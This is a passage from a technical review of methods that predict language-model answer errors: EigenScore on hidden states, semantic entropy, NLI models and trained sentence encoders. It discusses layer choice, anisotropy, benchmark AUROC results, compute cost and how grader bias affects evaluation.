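Image models provide some evidence that next-token training causes intermediate layers to work better than the final one. Skean and colleagues compared five image models, and only one, AIM, learns by predicting the next patch of an image from the previous ones. AIM worked best at its intermediate layers, while the other four improved steadily up to the final layer. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at most.

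Skean and colleagues link the middle layers' good performance to compression, which they measure with von Neumann entropy computed from the vectors of all the tokens in a single text. In Pythia, this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, so the token vectors there lie along fewer directions. The researchers argue that the model discards noise at this stage and keeps what matters.

Rizwan and colleagues saw the same drop in entropy but reached a different conclusion about the layers where it occurs. They trained probes to identify the token at each position. The probes did very well in the earliest layers, worst around the middle, somewhat better after that, and worse again near the end. Scores on most types of MTEB task also dipped at 40–60% of the model's depth, and the best scores came from the last few layers, though not always the very last. The middle layers therefore seemed to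 represent both wording and meaning poorly. A model that attends in both directions showed a similar dip while its entropy stayed roughly constant, so compression alone can't explain the dip.

The choice of tasks may account for part of the conflict. Skean and colleagues used classification, clustering and reranking. Rizwan and colleagues found the dip in classification but not in clustering or reranking, so an average over all three types would partly hide it. The two studies also used different models. Neither study measured how well the spread of sampled answers predicts errors, which is what matters for EigenScore. Wang and colleagues did measure this in their experiments with effective rank, and found that no choice of layers was always best.

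| Study | Models | Measure | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | AUROC of EigenScore on CoQA | Near the middle |
| Skean and colleagues | Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT | 32 embedding tasks | Often near the middle |
| Rizwan and colleagues | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 | Look-alike test and embedding tasks | Last few, not always the final one |
| Batra and colleagues | 25 small models, mostly encoders | Trained probes on 13 datasets | Varies with task and choice of tokens |

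It's also hard to find the best layer without labelled data. In 383 evaluations of encoder models, Batra and colleagues found that the best layer beat the final one by an average of 3.0 percentage points, but they needed labelled data to identify it. Their selection rule, which uses only the geometry of the vectors, gained 1.2 points, and picking the layer with the highest effective rank gained 0.45. Using labelled questions to choose a layer for an uncertainty score removes part of the appeal of a method without training, and the choice may not carry over to another model.

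### One token or an average

*INSIDE* also reports that the last token's vector worked better than an average over the answer's tokens. But Chen and colleagues took the last token's vector from the middle layer and the average from the final layer, and they had already found that the final layers perform worse. The improvement could therefore come from using the last token, from using the middle layer, or from both.

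Rizwan and colleagues compared the two options at the same layers and generally found the opposite. Averages passed the look-alike test more often than last tokens, by a clear margin on CounterFact and a smaller one on SugarCrepe++. An average includes the vectors of the content words, while the last token's vector depends on what attention has gathered from them. But the dip in the middle layers appeared mostly with averages. Last-token results tended to stay flat or rise slowly over those layers, so the best layer for one option may not be the best for the other.

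Batra and colleagues also found, on a larger scale, that the best layer depended on how the token states were combined. When they averaged the states, the best layer was in the first third of the model in 61.1% of runs. When they used only the summary token that encoders such as BERT place at the start of a text, it was in the last third in 66.8% of runs. A single token needs several layers to collect information from the rest of the text, while an average includes that information directly. These figures come mostly from encoders, and the study tested its generative models only on multiple-choice questions, so they don't establish which layer EigenScore should use.

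An average of hidden states used to score uncertainty should cover only the answer's tokens. The question's tokens come first and can't attend to the answer, so their vectors are the same for every sampled answer. If the question has 12 tokens and each answer has 3, then 12 of the 15 vectors in each average are identical. If the question's average and the two answers' averages are all perpendicular to each other and equally long, the averages over all 15 tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.94, even though the averages over the answers alone have a similarity of 0.

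For very short answers, the choice between the last token's vector and the average over all tokens hardly matters, and the two are identical when the answer is one token. In longer answers, the average weights every token equally, so a name that determines the answer counts no more than the word "the".

### Why all the cosines are high

Hidden states from one model tend to point in similar directions even when the texts are unrelated. Researchers call this anisotropy and often describe the vectors as occupying a narrow cone. Ethayarajh reported it in 2019 for the contextual word vectors of several models, including GPT-2.

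A simple model shows the effect. Suppose each answer vector is the sum of a part that all answers share, with length *m*, and an individual part with length 1 that is perpendicular to it. If the individual parts of two answers have a cosine similarity of *s*, the complete vectors have

$$\cos = \frac{m^2 + s}{m^2 + 1}$$

| Length of the shared part | Same individual part (*s* = 1) | Unrelated (*s* = 0) | Opposite (*s* = −1) | Von Neumann entropy of two unrelated answers |
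|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

A similarity of 0.9 can therefore mean that two answers are unrelated, and no fixed threshold works for every model or layer. A constant shared part does less harm than the high cosines suggest, because the order of the pairs doesn't change as long as *m* is constant. Comparisons between questions become misleading if the shared part is larger for some questions than for others. Two questions with equally unrelated answers would then get entropies of 0.56 and 0.20, and the first would be ranked as much more uncertain. This affects EigenScore less, because it doesn't scale the vectors to length 1 and the shared part mainly changes one of its ten eigenvalues.

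A few features with very large values can also dominate cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel called them rogue dimensions in 2021. Suppose 4,095 features vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, and one more feature has the value 100 in every vector. Two unrelated vectors then have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. If the large feature is 60 instead of 100 in one of them, perhaps because the answer ends with a different punctuation mark, the similarity falls to 0.58, even though that feature may have nothing to do with the answer's content.

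Chen and colleagues observed extreme values of this kind in the second-to-last layer of LLaMA-7B and limited them with feature clipping. For each feature, they cut off values that would be among the highest or lowest 0.2% in a stored sample of 3,000 token vectors. The clipping takes place above the middle layer that supplies the answer vectors, so it can affect EigenScore's distances only by changing which tokens the model generates. The results are consistent with this, because clipping also improved plain word overlap, which uses no vectors. In the four tests with and without clipping, it raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012 and word overlap's by 0.009 to 0.018.

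Centring removes the shared part by subtracting the average vector of a large reference collection, such as answers to many other questions. This changes the cosine between two answers but not their Euclidean distance, because the same vector is subtracted from both. EigenScore's own subtraction leaves the shared part in, as its large first eigenvalue shows. Subtracting the average of the sampled answers instead would not work, because with only two different answers the cosine would always be −1, whether they are paraphrases or contradictions.

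Dividing each centred feature by its standard deviation over the reference collection also removes the advantage of large features. Whitening goes further and removes the correlations between features:

$$w = C^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, and μ and *C* are the average and covariance matrix of the reference collection. After whitening, the collection has the same variance in every direction. For a model with 4,096 features, this requires more than 4,096 reference vectors or an added constant to make *C* invertible. Whitening also amplifies directions with little variation, which may be mostly noise. The sampled answers can't serve as the reference collection, because whitening would then give every set of ten different answers the same spread, and the score should measure differences in spread.

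A less anisotropic space isn't always better. When Batra and colleagues used the least anisotropic layer of each encoder, results averaged 0.88 points worse than with the final layer. They measured quality with trained probes, which can rescale features, so anisotropy should matter less for the probes than for raw distances. The result is still evidence against choosing layers by low anisotropy.

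### Converting a generative model into an encoder

Developers who want good text vectors from a generative model rarely use its hidden states as they are. LLM2Vec (BehnamGhader et al., 2024) changes the model in three steps. It first lets every token attend to the whole text instead of only to earlier tokens. It then trains the model to predict masked words from the context on both sides. Finally, it encodes each text twice with slight random noise and trains the model to place the two versions close together and other texts further away. An optional further stage trains the model on labelled pairs.

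Skean and colleagues found that two LLM2Vec versions of Llama 3 8B produced more stable vectors than the original when the researchers made small changes to the input, such as swapping characters. This shows robustness to typing errors, which is a weaker property than giving paraphrases similar vectors. The choice of layer still matters after conversion. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) found that the best intermediate layer beat the final layer on embedding tasks by at least 2% in an LLM2Vec model, Pythia and Mamba.

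Two other techniques leave the model's weights unchanged. Echo embeddings, from Springer and colleagues, give the model the same text twice and use the vectors from the second copy. Every token in the second copy can attend to the entire first copy, so its vector can reflect the whole text even though the model only attends backward. Jiang and colleagues put the text into a prompt that asks for its meaning in one word, and use the vector at the point where the model would write that word. The word depends on the meaning of the whole text, so a vector that is good for predicting it should also be a good summary.

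Neither technique involves training, so both suggest that the original model already computes much about a text's meaning, but that the vector at the end of ordinary text is a poor place to find it. This supports decoding meaning from hidden states more than measuring raw distances between them. The evidence isn't conclusive for EigenScore, because embedding benchmarks compare texts on many topics, while an uncertainty score compares answers to a single question.

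EigenScore uses vectors the model already computed while writing the answers. Echo embeddings and one-word prompts also reduce this compute advantage of hidden states, because they require the model to process every answer again. If the generating model has 8 billion parameters, that extra pass takes more compute than running a typical small sentence encoder.

Fully converting a generative model into an embedding model doesn't end the influence of wording. Rizwan and colleagues tested two such converted models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a 12-billion-parameter model based on Gemma 3. Both were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor usually names a different entity. On SugarCrepe++, they did well when the main object changed but poorly when only a colour, a size or the relation between two objects changed.

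### The fact that the question asks about

Even a vector that represents the overall meaning of an answer may be unsuitable for measuring uncertainty. Suppose a model is asked who wrote *On the Origin of Species* and gives three answers: "Charles Darwin, in 1859", "Charles Darwin, in 1869" and "Alfred Wallace, in 1859". The first two agree on the author and the third doesn't, but the second and third each differ from the first in one detail. The comparison therefore has to give more weight to the author than to the year. If the question were about the publication date, the year would need more weight.

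Hidden states may capture an answer's meaning better than a sentence encoder that receives only the answer. The model computes them with the question in its context, so attention can in principle favour the part of the answer that matters. But next-token training does little to make the model keep this emphasis in the last token's vector once the answer is complete, and experiments so far don't show that it does.

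Hoche and colleagues ran the most direct test and measured an average cosine similarity of 0.87 between contradictory answers that end in the same words. Because of anisotropy, this figure means little without the similarity between agreeing answers that share an ending. The vectors would still separate agreement from conflict if agreeing answers scored 0.99, but not if they scored 0.88. Hoche and colleagues don't report that score, and they used the final layer, where the shared ending should have the most influence. A fairer test would match agreeing and conflicting pairs for length, wording and ending, and repeat the comparison at the middle layer that EigenScore uses.

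We can't tell from EigenScore's AUROC whether hidden states capture an answer's meaning or mostly its wording. Sampled answers that state different facts usually also use different words, so a score that mostly followed wording would still predict many errors.

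## Which way of comparing answers predicts errors best?

The fairest way to rank methods of comparing answers is to test them all on the same sampled answers, because changing the model, dataset or grader can affect AUROC more than changing the method does. Hoche and colleagues did this in September 2026 for 18 combinations of model and dataset. An off-the-shelf sentence encoder predicted errors better than hidden states on average, though most of its lead came from questions about images. A small encoder that the team trained to compare answers beat both by a wide margin.

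### Answer pairs chosen to mislead

Hoche and colleagues first tried the comparison steps on pairs of answers whose relation they already knew, choosing each set of pairs to test a suspected weakness. To test the sentence encoder, they took right answers to NQ-Open questions and had Llama-3.1-8B replace the key fact and keep the rest of the sentence. For example, one answer names Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*, and its copy names Alfred Wallace. To test hidden states, they searched the sampled answers for a right and a wrong one with the same last four words, such as "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film". To test the NLI model, they paired the shortest right answer to each question with the longest. A final set paired full-sentence answers with the dataset's bare reference answers.

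| Pairs | Do the answers agree? | Comparison step | Average score | Score from the trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers and copies with the key fact changed | No | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 491 pairs with a shared ending | No | Hidden states | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 pairs of shortest and longest right answers | Yes | NLI model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 sentences and bare reference answers | Yes | NLI model | 0.27 | 0.57 |
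| The same 1,000 pairs | Yes | Sentence encoder | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The sentence encoder's scores are the strongest evidence against comparing answers by similarity, because they cover both conflicting and agreeing pairs. The encoder gave 0.91 to contradictions and 0.36 to matching answers in different forms, so no single threshold would work well for both. There is still no hidden-state score for agreeing pairs.

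Hoche and colleagues attribute the NLI model's low score to the extra detail in the longer answer. "Charles Darwin" doesn't entail that he published the book in 1859. But the longer answer does entail the shorter one, and the score of 0.29 averages the entailment probabilities in both directions. If the model had always given entailment from longer to shorter a probability near 1, the average would have been about 0.5 or higher. It must often have given that direction a low probability too, perhaps because a bare name is not a statement.

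The shortest and longest of twenty answers are also an extreme pair. On ordinary pairs, the NLI model that Kuhn and colleagues tested usually agreed with human labels. The trained encoder had an advantage in these tests because its training examples came from another part of NQ-Open, with answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

### The same twenty answers under each method

For the main experiment, the team used three text models (Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B) and three vision-language models (Idefics2-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B), with three datasets for each group. The prompts set no limit on length, so a model could answer with one word or with several facts in a full sentence. The table gives the average AUROC, with the text and image columns each averaged over three datasets:

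| Comparison step | Spread score | Text questions | Image questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model, yes-or-no decisions | Semantic entropy | 0.580 | 0.641 | 0.610 |
| NLI model, graded | Kernel Language Entropy (heat kernel) | 0.674 | 0.681 | 0.677 |
| Hidden states | Von Neumann entropy | 0.660 | 0.613 | 0.635 |
| Sentence encoder | Von Neumann entropy | 0.682 | 0.676 | 0.679 |
| Trained encoder | Von Neumann entropy | 0.786 | 0.731 | 0.759 |
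| None | Token entropy of one answer | 0.665 | 0.616 | 0.640 |

Semantic entropy scored lower than hidden states in Hoche and colleagues' results, although they call hidden states the weakest option. Their description fits only if we judge the NLI model by its results with Kernel Language Entropy. Both methods use the same NLI model, but semantic entropy turns the model's output into yes-or-no decisions, while Kernel Language Entropy, as the team ran it, keeps the entailment probabilities. Kernel Language Entropy's AUROC was 0.067 higher than semantic entropy's.

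In three of the 18 combinations, semantic entropy with the NLI model did worse than guessing. Its AUROC for Phi-3.5-mini was 0.458 on TriviaQA and 0.436 on WebQuestions, so it tended to measure more disagreement when Phi-3.5-mini was right. Replacing the NLI model with the trained encoder, while keeping the same answers and entropy formula, raised the AUROC to 0.843 and 0.733. This shows that the answers contained a strong sign of error that the NLI model's comparisons had failed to capture.

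The hidden-state method used twenty answers and did no better than token entropy, which needs only one.

### Hidden states against a sentence encoder

The rows for hidden states and the off-the-shelf encoder give the cleanest comparison in the study, because only the source of the vectors differs. Both methods represent each answer by one vector, take cosine similarities and compute the von Neumann entropy. The encoder led by 0.044 overall. It led in all nine combinations of model and dataset on image questions, but its average lead on text questions was only 0.022.

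One of the nine text results for hidden states seems to be missing. The AUROC printed for Mistral-7B on TriviaQA equals the average of the other two models' values to three decimals, as does the calibration error. We also get the overall average of 0.635 only if we omit this entry. In the remaining eight text combinations, hidden states and the encoder each did better in four, and the encoder's average lead falls to 0.012.

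On text questions, the better method depended on the model and the dataset. With Phi-3.5-mini, the encoder did better on all three datasets, scoring 0.808 on TriviaQA against 0.580 for hidden states. With Mistral-7B on WebQuestions, hidden states scored 0.651, while the encoder, at 0.493, was no better than guessing. Different models answered the image questions, so we can't tell whether hidden states did worse there because of the images or the models.

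The experiment probably understates how well hidden states can predict errors, because the team took them from the last layer, and a middle layer worked better for EigenScore. The study also didn't test EigenScore as published, because its spread score differs from EigenScore's log-determinant. Using a middle layer could have removed the encoder's small lead on text. The encoder's lead on images was about five times as large, so removing it would have taken a bigger improvement.

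### An encoder trained on right and wrong answers

The trained encoder starts from the same off-the-shelf model, Sentence-T5 Large, and learns from a language model's right and wrong answers. To collect these, Hoche and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions ten times. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, compared each answer with the reference and labelled it right or wrong. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one.

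Each training example consists of two right answers, *a* and *p*, and a wrong answer *n*, all to the same question. The encoder reads the question together with each answer and averages its token vectors into one answer vector. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(a,n) - \cos(a,p) + 0.2\big)$$

The loss is zero when *a*'s similarity to the other right answer exceeds its similarity to the wrong answer by at least 0.2. If these similarities are 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 0.1. Training then pushes the wrong answer's vector away and pulls the right answers' vectors together.

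The training uses right-or-wrong labels in place of judgments about meaning, which assumes that all right answers to a question mean the same thing. This holds for "What is the capital of France?" but not for "Name a city in France", where the training would treat Lyon and Marseille as equivalent because both are right. It never uses two wrong answers as a matching pair, since they may be wrong in different ways.

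The team varied the training to see what produced the improvement. All five versions in this table use von Neumann entropy:

| Version of the encoder | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.679 |
| Trained on pairs of right answers only | 0.650 |
| Trained to separate right answers from answers to other questions | 0.705 |
| Trained to separate right and wrong answers to the same question | 0.759 |
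| The same, but without seeing the question | 0.742 |

Answers to other questions are a poor contrast because the encoder can separate them by topic. A wrong answer to the same question usually shares the topic and much of the phrasing, so the encoder has to rely on the fact that differs. The starting model mattered little, since six sentence encoders ended up between 0.750 and 0.759 after the same training. Changing the margin and the learning rate gave results from 0.749 to 0.765, so the published settings were not the best.

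A further check suggests that the encoder gives more weight to the relevant fact. A token with a longer vector has more influence on the average, so the vector's length indicates the token's importance. In 232 correct answers from Mistral-7B to TriviaQA questions, the token with the longest vector was inside the reference answer 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a random token.

The team also used these lengths to weight token entropy, so that uncertainty about filler words counts less. The weighting raised the average AUROC for a single answer from 0.640 to 0.678, but it lowered the AUROC on HotpotQA for all three models. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine several facts. Weights that concentrate on the final answer may discard useful signs of uncertainty elsewhere, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

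### Agreement or correctness

Because the encoder was trained on right and wrong answers, it may have learned to recognize correct ones. Training pulls right answers together but never wrong ones, so the encoder could have learned to cluster right answers and scatter wrong ones. The score would then measure more than how far the answers agree, and a high AUROC would partly reflect the encoder's own knowledge of the facts.

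Hoche and colleagues reply that the encoder learns only which answers match. They compare "The capital of France is Paris" with a reworded version and find a similarity of 0.975. When Madrid replaces Paris in both sentences, the similarity is 0.980. These examples are slim evidence, since the two sentences in each pair use the same words in a different order.

The version of the encoder that never saw the question kept most of the improvement, with an AUROC of 0.742 compared with 0.679 before training. Without the question, the encoder usually has less information for judging whether an answer is right, so recognition of correct answers is unlikely to explain most of the gain. The test isn't conclusive, because an answer written as a full sentence often restates the question.

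### Comparison step or spread score?

Hoche and colleagues conclude that the comparison step limits current methods more than the spread score does. Replacing the NLI model with the trained encoder raised the average AUROC of every method that used it:

| Spread score | With the NLI model | With the trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
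| Kernel Language Entropy (heat kernel) | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Kernel Language Entropy (Matérn kernel, an alternative to the heat kernel) | 0.682 | 0.756 |

The trained encoder improved 120 of 126 results, counting those for the vector-based methods and token entropy. The exceptions were the three HotpotQA results for token entropy and three results for Kernel Language Entropy on ADVQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions about images. The best argument for the conclusion is that the improvement was consistent across models not used in the training.

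The choice of spread score still matters, because the best and worst rows differ by 0.072 with the NLI model and by 0.032 with the trained encoder. Most of that remaining gap depends on the similarity threshold above which two answers count as equivalent. The team fixed it at 0.5 in advance. In a separate test of discrete semantic entropy, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the AUROC from 0.656 to 0.751. A well-chosen threshold would therefore almost close the gap to the graded scores, but finding it takes labelled data.

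Replacing the NLI model with the trained encoder also improved ranking much more than calibration. The team converted both scores to confidences and, for Kernel Language Entropy with the heat kernel, found an average calibration error across the six datasets of 0.146 with the NLI model and 0.142 with the trained encoder.

Hoche and colleagues designed both the encoder and the tests in which competing methods fail. They favoured the competing methods in some ways, by giving Kernel Language Entropy the settings that worked best for it and leaving their own threshold untuned. But they trained their encoder on 1,720 questions with labelled answers, and no other comparison step was trained this way. They had not yet released the code and weights when the paper appeared, so other researchers could not immediately check the results.

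A fairer comparison would give every method the same training examples. Researchers could fine-tune the NLI model on them, or learn a projection of the hidden states that moves right answers closer together and wrong ones farther away. If the projected hidden states predicted errors as well as the trained encoder, this would suggest that the original hidden states already contained the meaning in a form that raw distances don't reflect. However, each generating model would need its own projection, whereas one trained encoder worked for six models.

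### Two broader benchmarks

*OpenHalDet*, the June 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, covers far more than short factual questions. Its 17 datasets include mathematics, code and answers based on retrieved documents. These AUROC values are averages over its four main models:

| Method | Question answering | Retrieved documents | Mathematics | Code | All 17 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
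| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an NLI model | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

EigenScore predicts errors much better than semantic entropy on mathematics. The models write out their reasoning step by step on these problems, and semantic entropy probably puts nearly every long solution in its own group. EigenScore's advantage doesn't have to come from measuring meaning better, because plain word overlap predicted errors slightly better than EigenScore did.

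None of the hundreds of AUROC values in the benchmark's main table is below 0.5, although many are just above it. Some useless methods should fall below 0.5 by chance, so the benchmark may reverse the scores of methods that do, which would make the weakest methods look better than they are. For Qwen3-8B, perplexity and length-normalized entropy also have identical values in four of the eight task categories, even though perplexity uses one answer and length-normalized entropy uses five. At least one set of values is probably a copying error, so perplexity's lead is less certain than it looks.

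Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 uncertainty scores in a study from May 2026. They used three older models, Mistral-7B and the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, and gave the sampling methods a shared set of ten answers at temperature 1. The four tasks define an error differently:

- a wrong short answer to a question generated from Wikipedia;
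- a long answer with too few claims that Wikipedia supports;
- an answer that accepts a question about something nonexistent instead of rejecting it;
- a statement that the supplied text doesn't support, even if the statement is true.

The table shows selected AUROC values, averaged over the three models. "Average entailment" uses the NLI model's entailment probabilities for all pairs of answers without forming groups:

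| Method | Short answers | Long answers | Nonexistent subjects | Faithfulness to supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Average entailment | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Word overlap (Rouge-L) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Length of the answer | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

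For short answers, every method does better than guessing, but EigenScore does only as well as counting the answer's tokens. The models got 86% to 93% of these questions wrong, though, and the results for Llama 2 7B are based on only 130 right answers.

On faithfulness to a supplied text, all four methods that compare answers scored below 0.5, meaning that responses with greater disagreement tended to have *fewer* errors. Longer responses contained more unsupported statements, and length alone predicted errors better than any of the four methods. With Llama 2 13B, the error rate was 27% in the shortest fifth of responses and 85% in the longest fifth. A longer response has more chances to include an unsupported statement, and the amount of disagreement among other sampled responses doesn't reflect that.

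### Why the rankings disagree

The three studies place semantic entropy differently relative to hidden states. The table uses the text questions from the first study, all question answering from the second and the short answers from the third:

| Study | Hidden states | Semantic entropy | Graded use of an NLI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoche and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 (Kernel Language Entropy) |
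| Li and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 (SelfCheckGPT) |
| Agnimo and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 (average entailment) |

Semantic entropy is behind hidden states in the first study, level in the second and ahead in the third. Methods that use an NLI model's output in graded form beat semantic entropy by 0.05 to 0.09 in every study, and hidden states by 0.01 to 0.14. Much of semantic entropy's weakness may come from forcing each pair of answers into "same" or "different". That would also explain why its rank changes between studies. Two equivalent answers of unequal length can fail the strict two-way test, so the result depends on how freely the models phrase their answers. The prompts in the first study put no limits on phrasing.

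The studies also used different hidden-state methods. Hoche and colleagues combined last-layer vectors with von Neumann entropy. The other two studies used EigenScore's log-determinant. Agnimo and colleagues computed it from the last token's vector, while Li and colleagues by default averaged the vectors of the answer's tokens. The generating models, graders and number of sampled answers differed as well, so we can't attribute the change in ranking to any one difference.

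Agnimo and colleagues measured how well a ranking of methods carries over to new tasks and new models. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. With the same model on different tasks, τ averaged only 0.09 to 0.13. If there are no ties, a method that beats another on one task then has about a 55% chance of beating it on another task. With the same task and different models, τ was 0.66 for short answers and 0.71 for long ones, but only 0.30 for nonexistent subjects and 0.34 for faithfulness.

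A ranking from short factual questions is therefore a fairly good guide to how the methods will rank with other models on similar questions, but it is almost no guide to how they will rank on summaries or retrieved documents. The trained encoder's large lead has been shown only on short questions about facts and images.

### Computing time

Hoche and colleagues timed each method after the twenty answers already existed:

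| Comparison step | Seconds per question | Hours per million questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.01 | 3 |
| Sentence encoder, trained or not | 0.03 to 0.04 | 8 to 11 |
| NLI model | 1.1 to 1.2 | 310 to 340 |

The NLI model is slow because it may need 380 comparisons for twenty answers, though it needs at most 90 for ten and 20 for five. If its time is proportional to the number of comparisons, it would take about 0.3 seconds for ten answers. An encoder's time grows only in proportion to the number of answers. However, the trained encoder's developers first had to generate and label 31,600 answers before training it, which only has to be done once.

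Comparing hidden states is the fastest option, but it saves only 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per question over an encoder, very little next to the time needed to generate twenty answers. The saving over an NLI model is also proportionally smaller once generation time is included, at 19% of the total time in the experiments of Wang and colleagues.

*INSIDE*, by Chen and colleagues, estimated that EigenScore was about ten times as efficient as SelfCheckGPT, but that ratio applies to one particular second model and set-up. The times from Hoche and colleagues imply that EigenScore compares answers about three times as fast as a small encoder that reads each answer once, with almost no difference in total time.

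For all these methods, generating several answers takes more compute than comparing them. Li and colleagues included generation when they measured compute for Llama-3.2-3B, and found that methods that generate repeatedly consistently used more than those that reuse a single answer. The extra compute brought little benefit on question answering, where scores that needed less were often as accurate. Repeated generation was more competitive on reasoning and code.

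Hidden states are also available only to people who run an open model themselves. If their software doesn't save the right layer's vectors during generation, the model has to process every answer again, which can take at least as much computation as running a small encoder.

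## How far do the results depend on how correctness is judged?

Every AUROC given so far depends on a grader's labels, and changing the grader can reverse which method does better. In tests from 2025, EigenScore beat semantic entropy on average when answers were graded by word overlap, but did worse than semantic entropy when a language model graded them.

### Five kinds of grader

| Grader | Rule for a right answer | Used by |
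|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Rouge-L between answer and reference reaches a threshold | Kuhn and colleagues (0.3), Wang and colleagues (0.5) |
| Sentence similarity | Cosine similarity of two sentence-encoder vectors exceeds a threshold | Chen and colleagues (0.9) |
| Exact match | The answer is the same text as the reference | Chen and colleagues, in an appendix |
| LLM grader | A language model compares the answer with the reference | Farquhar, Hoche, Li and their colleagues |
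| Human labels | People compare the answer with the reference | Mostly samples of a few hundred answers, to check the other graders |

Rouge-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. If this sequence has *ℓ* words, the answer *n* and the reference *m*, the usual version of the score is

$$\text{Rouge-L} = \frac{2\ell}{n+m}$$

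*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of several detection methods, gives an example in which scoring by word overlap marks a correct answer wrong. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813". The reply has twelve words and shares one with the reference, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15, which counts as wrong even with a lenient threshold of 0.3.

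The formula sets a maximum length for a right answer. The table shows that maximum for answers that contain the whole reference, if the score has to exceed the threshold:

| Threshold | One-word reference | Four-word reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 words | 22 words |
| 0.5 | 2 words | 11 words |
| 0.7 | 1 word | 7 words |

Rouge-L can also count wrong answers as correct. "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" because one of the two words matches. A variant called Rouge-L recall measures only the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, so extra words don't lower the score. But a model could then pass by listing several answers.

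Grading by sentence similarity has related problems. The encoder that Hoche and colleagues tested rated contradictions as far more similar than equivalent answers in different forms, so it would make a poor grader. This result doesn't show how often Chen and colleagues' labels were wrong, because they graded with a different encoder.

### Random errors and biased errors

Grading errors do little harm to a ranking of methods if they are unrelated to the uncertainty scores. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive the effect. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and *b* the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their formula then simplifies to

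$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)(a + b - 1)$$

If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 measures as 0.74, and a true AUROC of 0.70 measures as 0.66. Both figures move towards 0.5, but the better method still scores higher.

The ranking is no longer reliable when the grader's errors and the uncertainty scores depend on the same thing, such as the length of the answer. Suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, and half of each group is right. Length then doesn't predict correctness, and its true AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the grader marks every long answer wrong and makes no other mistakes. It labels 50 short answers right, and the other 50 short answers and all 100 long ones wrong. If we use length as the uncertainty score, two thirds of the answers labelled wrong score higher than every answer labelled right, and the rest tie.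 Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.83.

A perfect detector would also have an AUROC of 0.83 with this grader, the same as the useless score. It gives every truly wrong answer a higher score than any right one, but it can't separate the 50 long right answers from the 50 short right ones.

*The Illusion of Progress* tests the effect of answer length directly by repeating the sentences in Mistral-7B's answers without changing any facts. After four repetitions on NQ-Open, a detector's AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964, but the paper doesn't say which detector.

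### Does the spread of hidden states follow length?

Every additional token is another chance for two sampled answers to differ. If the model picks its most likely token 90% of the time at each step, 73% of three-token answers will have the most likely wording, but only 21% of fifteen-token answers will. Longer answers therefore vary more in wording, which tends to raise EigenScore even when the meaning is the same.

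*The Illusion of Progress* reports correlations between answer length and several scores, for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B:

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.31 | −0.75 |
| Perplexity | 0.84 | −0.42 |

EigenScore correlates strongly with answer length on both models, more strongly than semantic entropy does. But this doesn't show that length causes the spread that EigenScore measures, because difficult questions may lead to both longer answers and real disagreement among them. EigenScore would then correlate with length even if it measured meaning perfectly. The study doesn't compare only answers of similar length, which would help separate these explanations.

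Santilli and colleagues also found that several uncertainty scores depend on length, with some rising and others falling as length increases. They didn't test EigenScore, which measures hidden-state spread, so the evidence on that measure comes from the two models in the other study.

### EigenScore and semantic entropy under two graders

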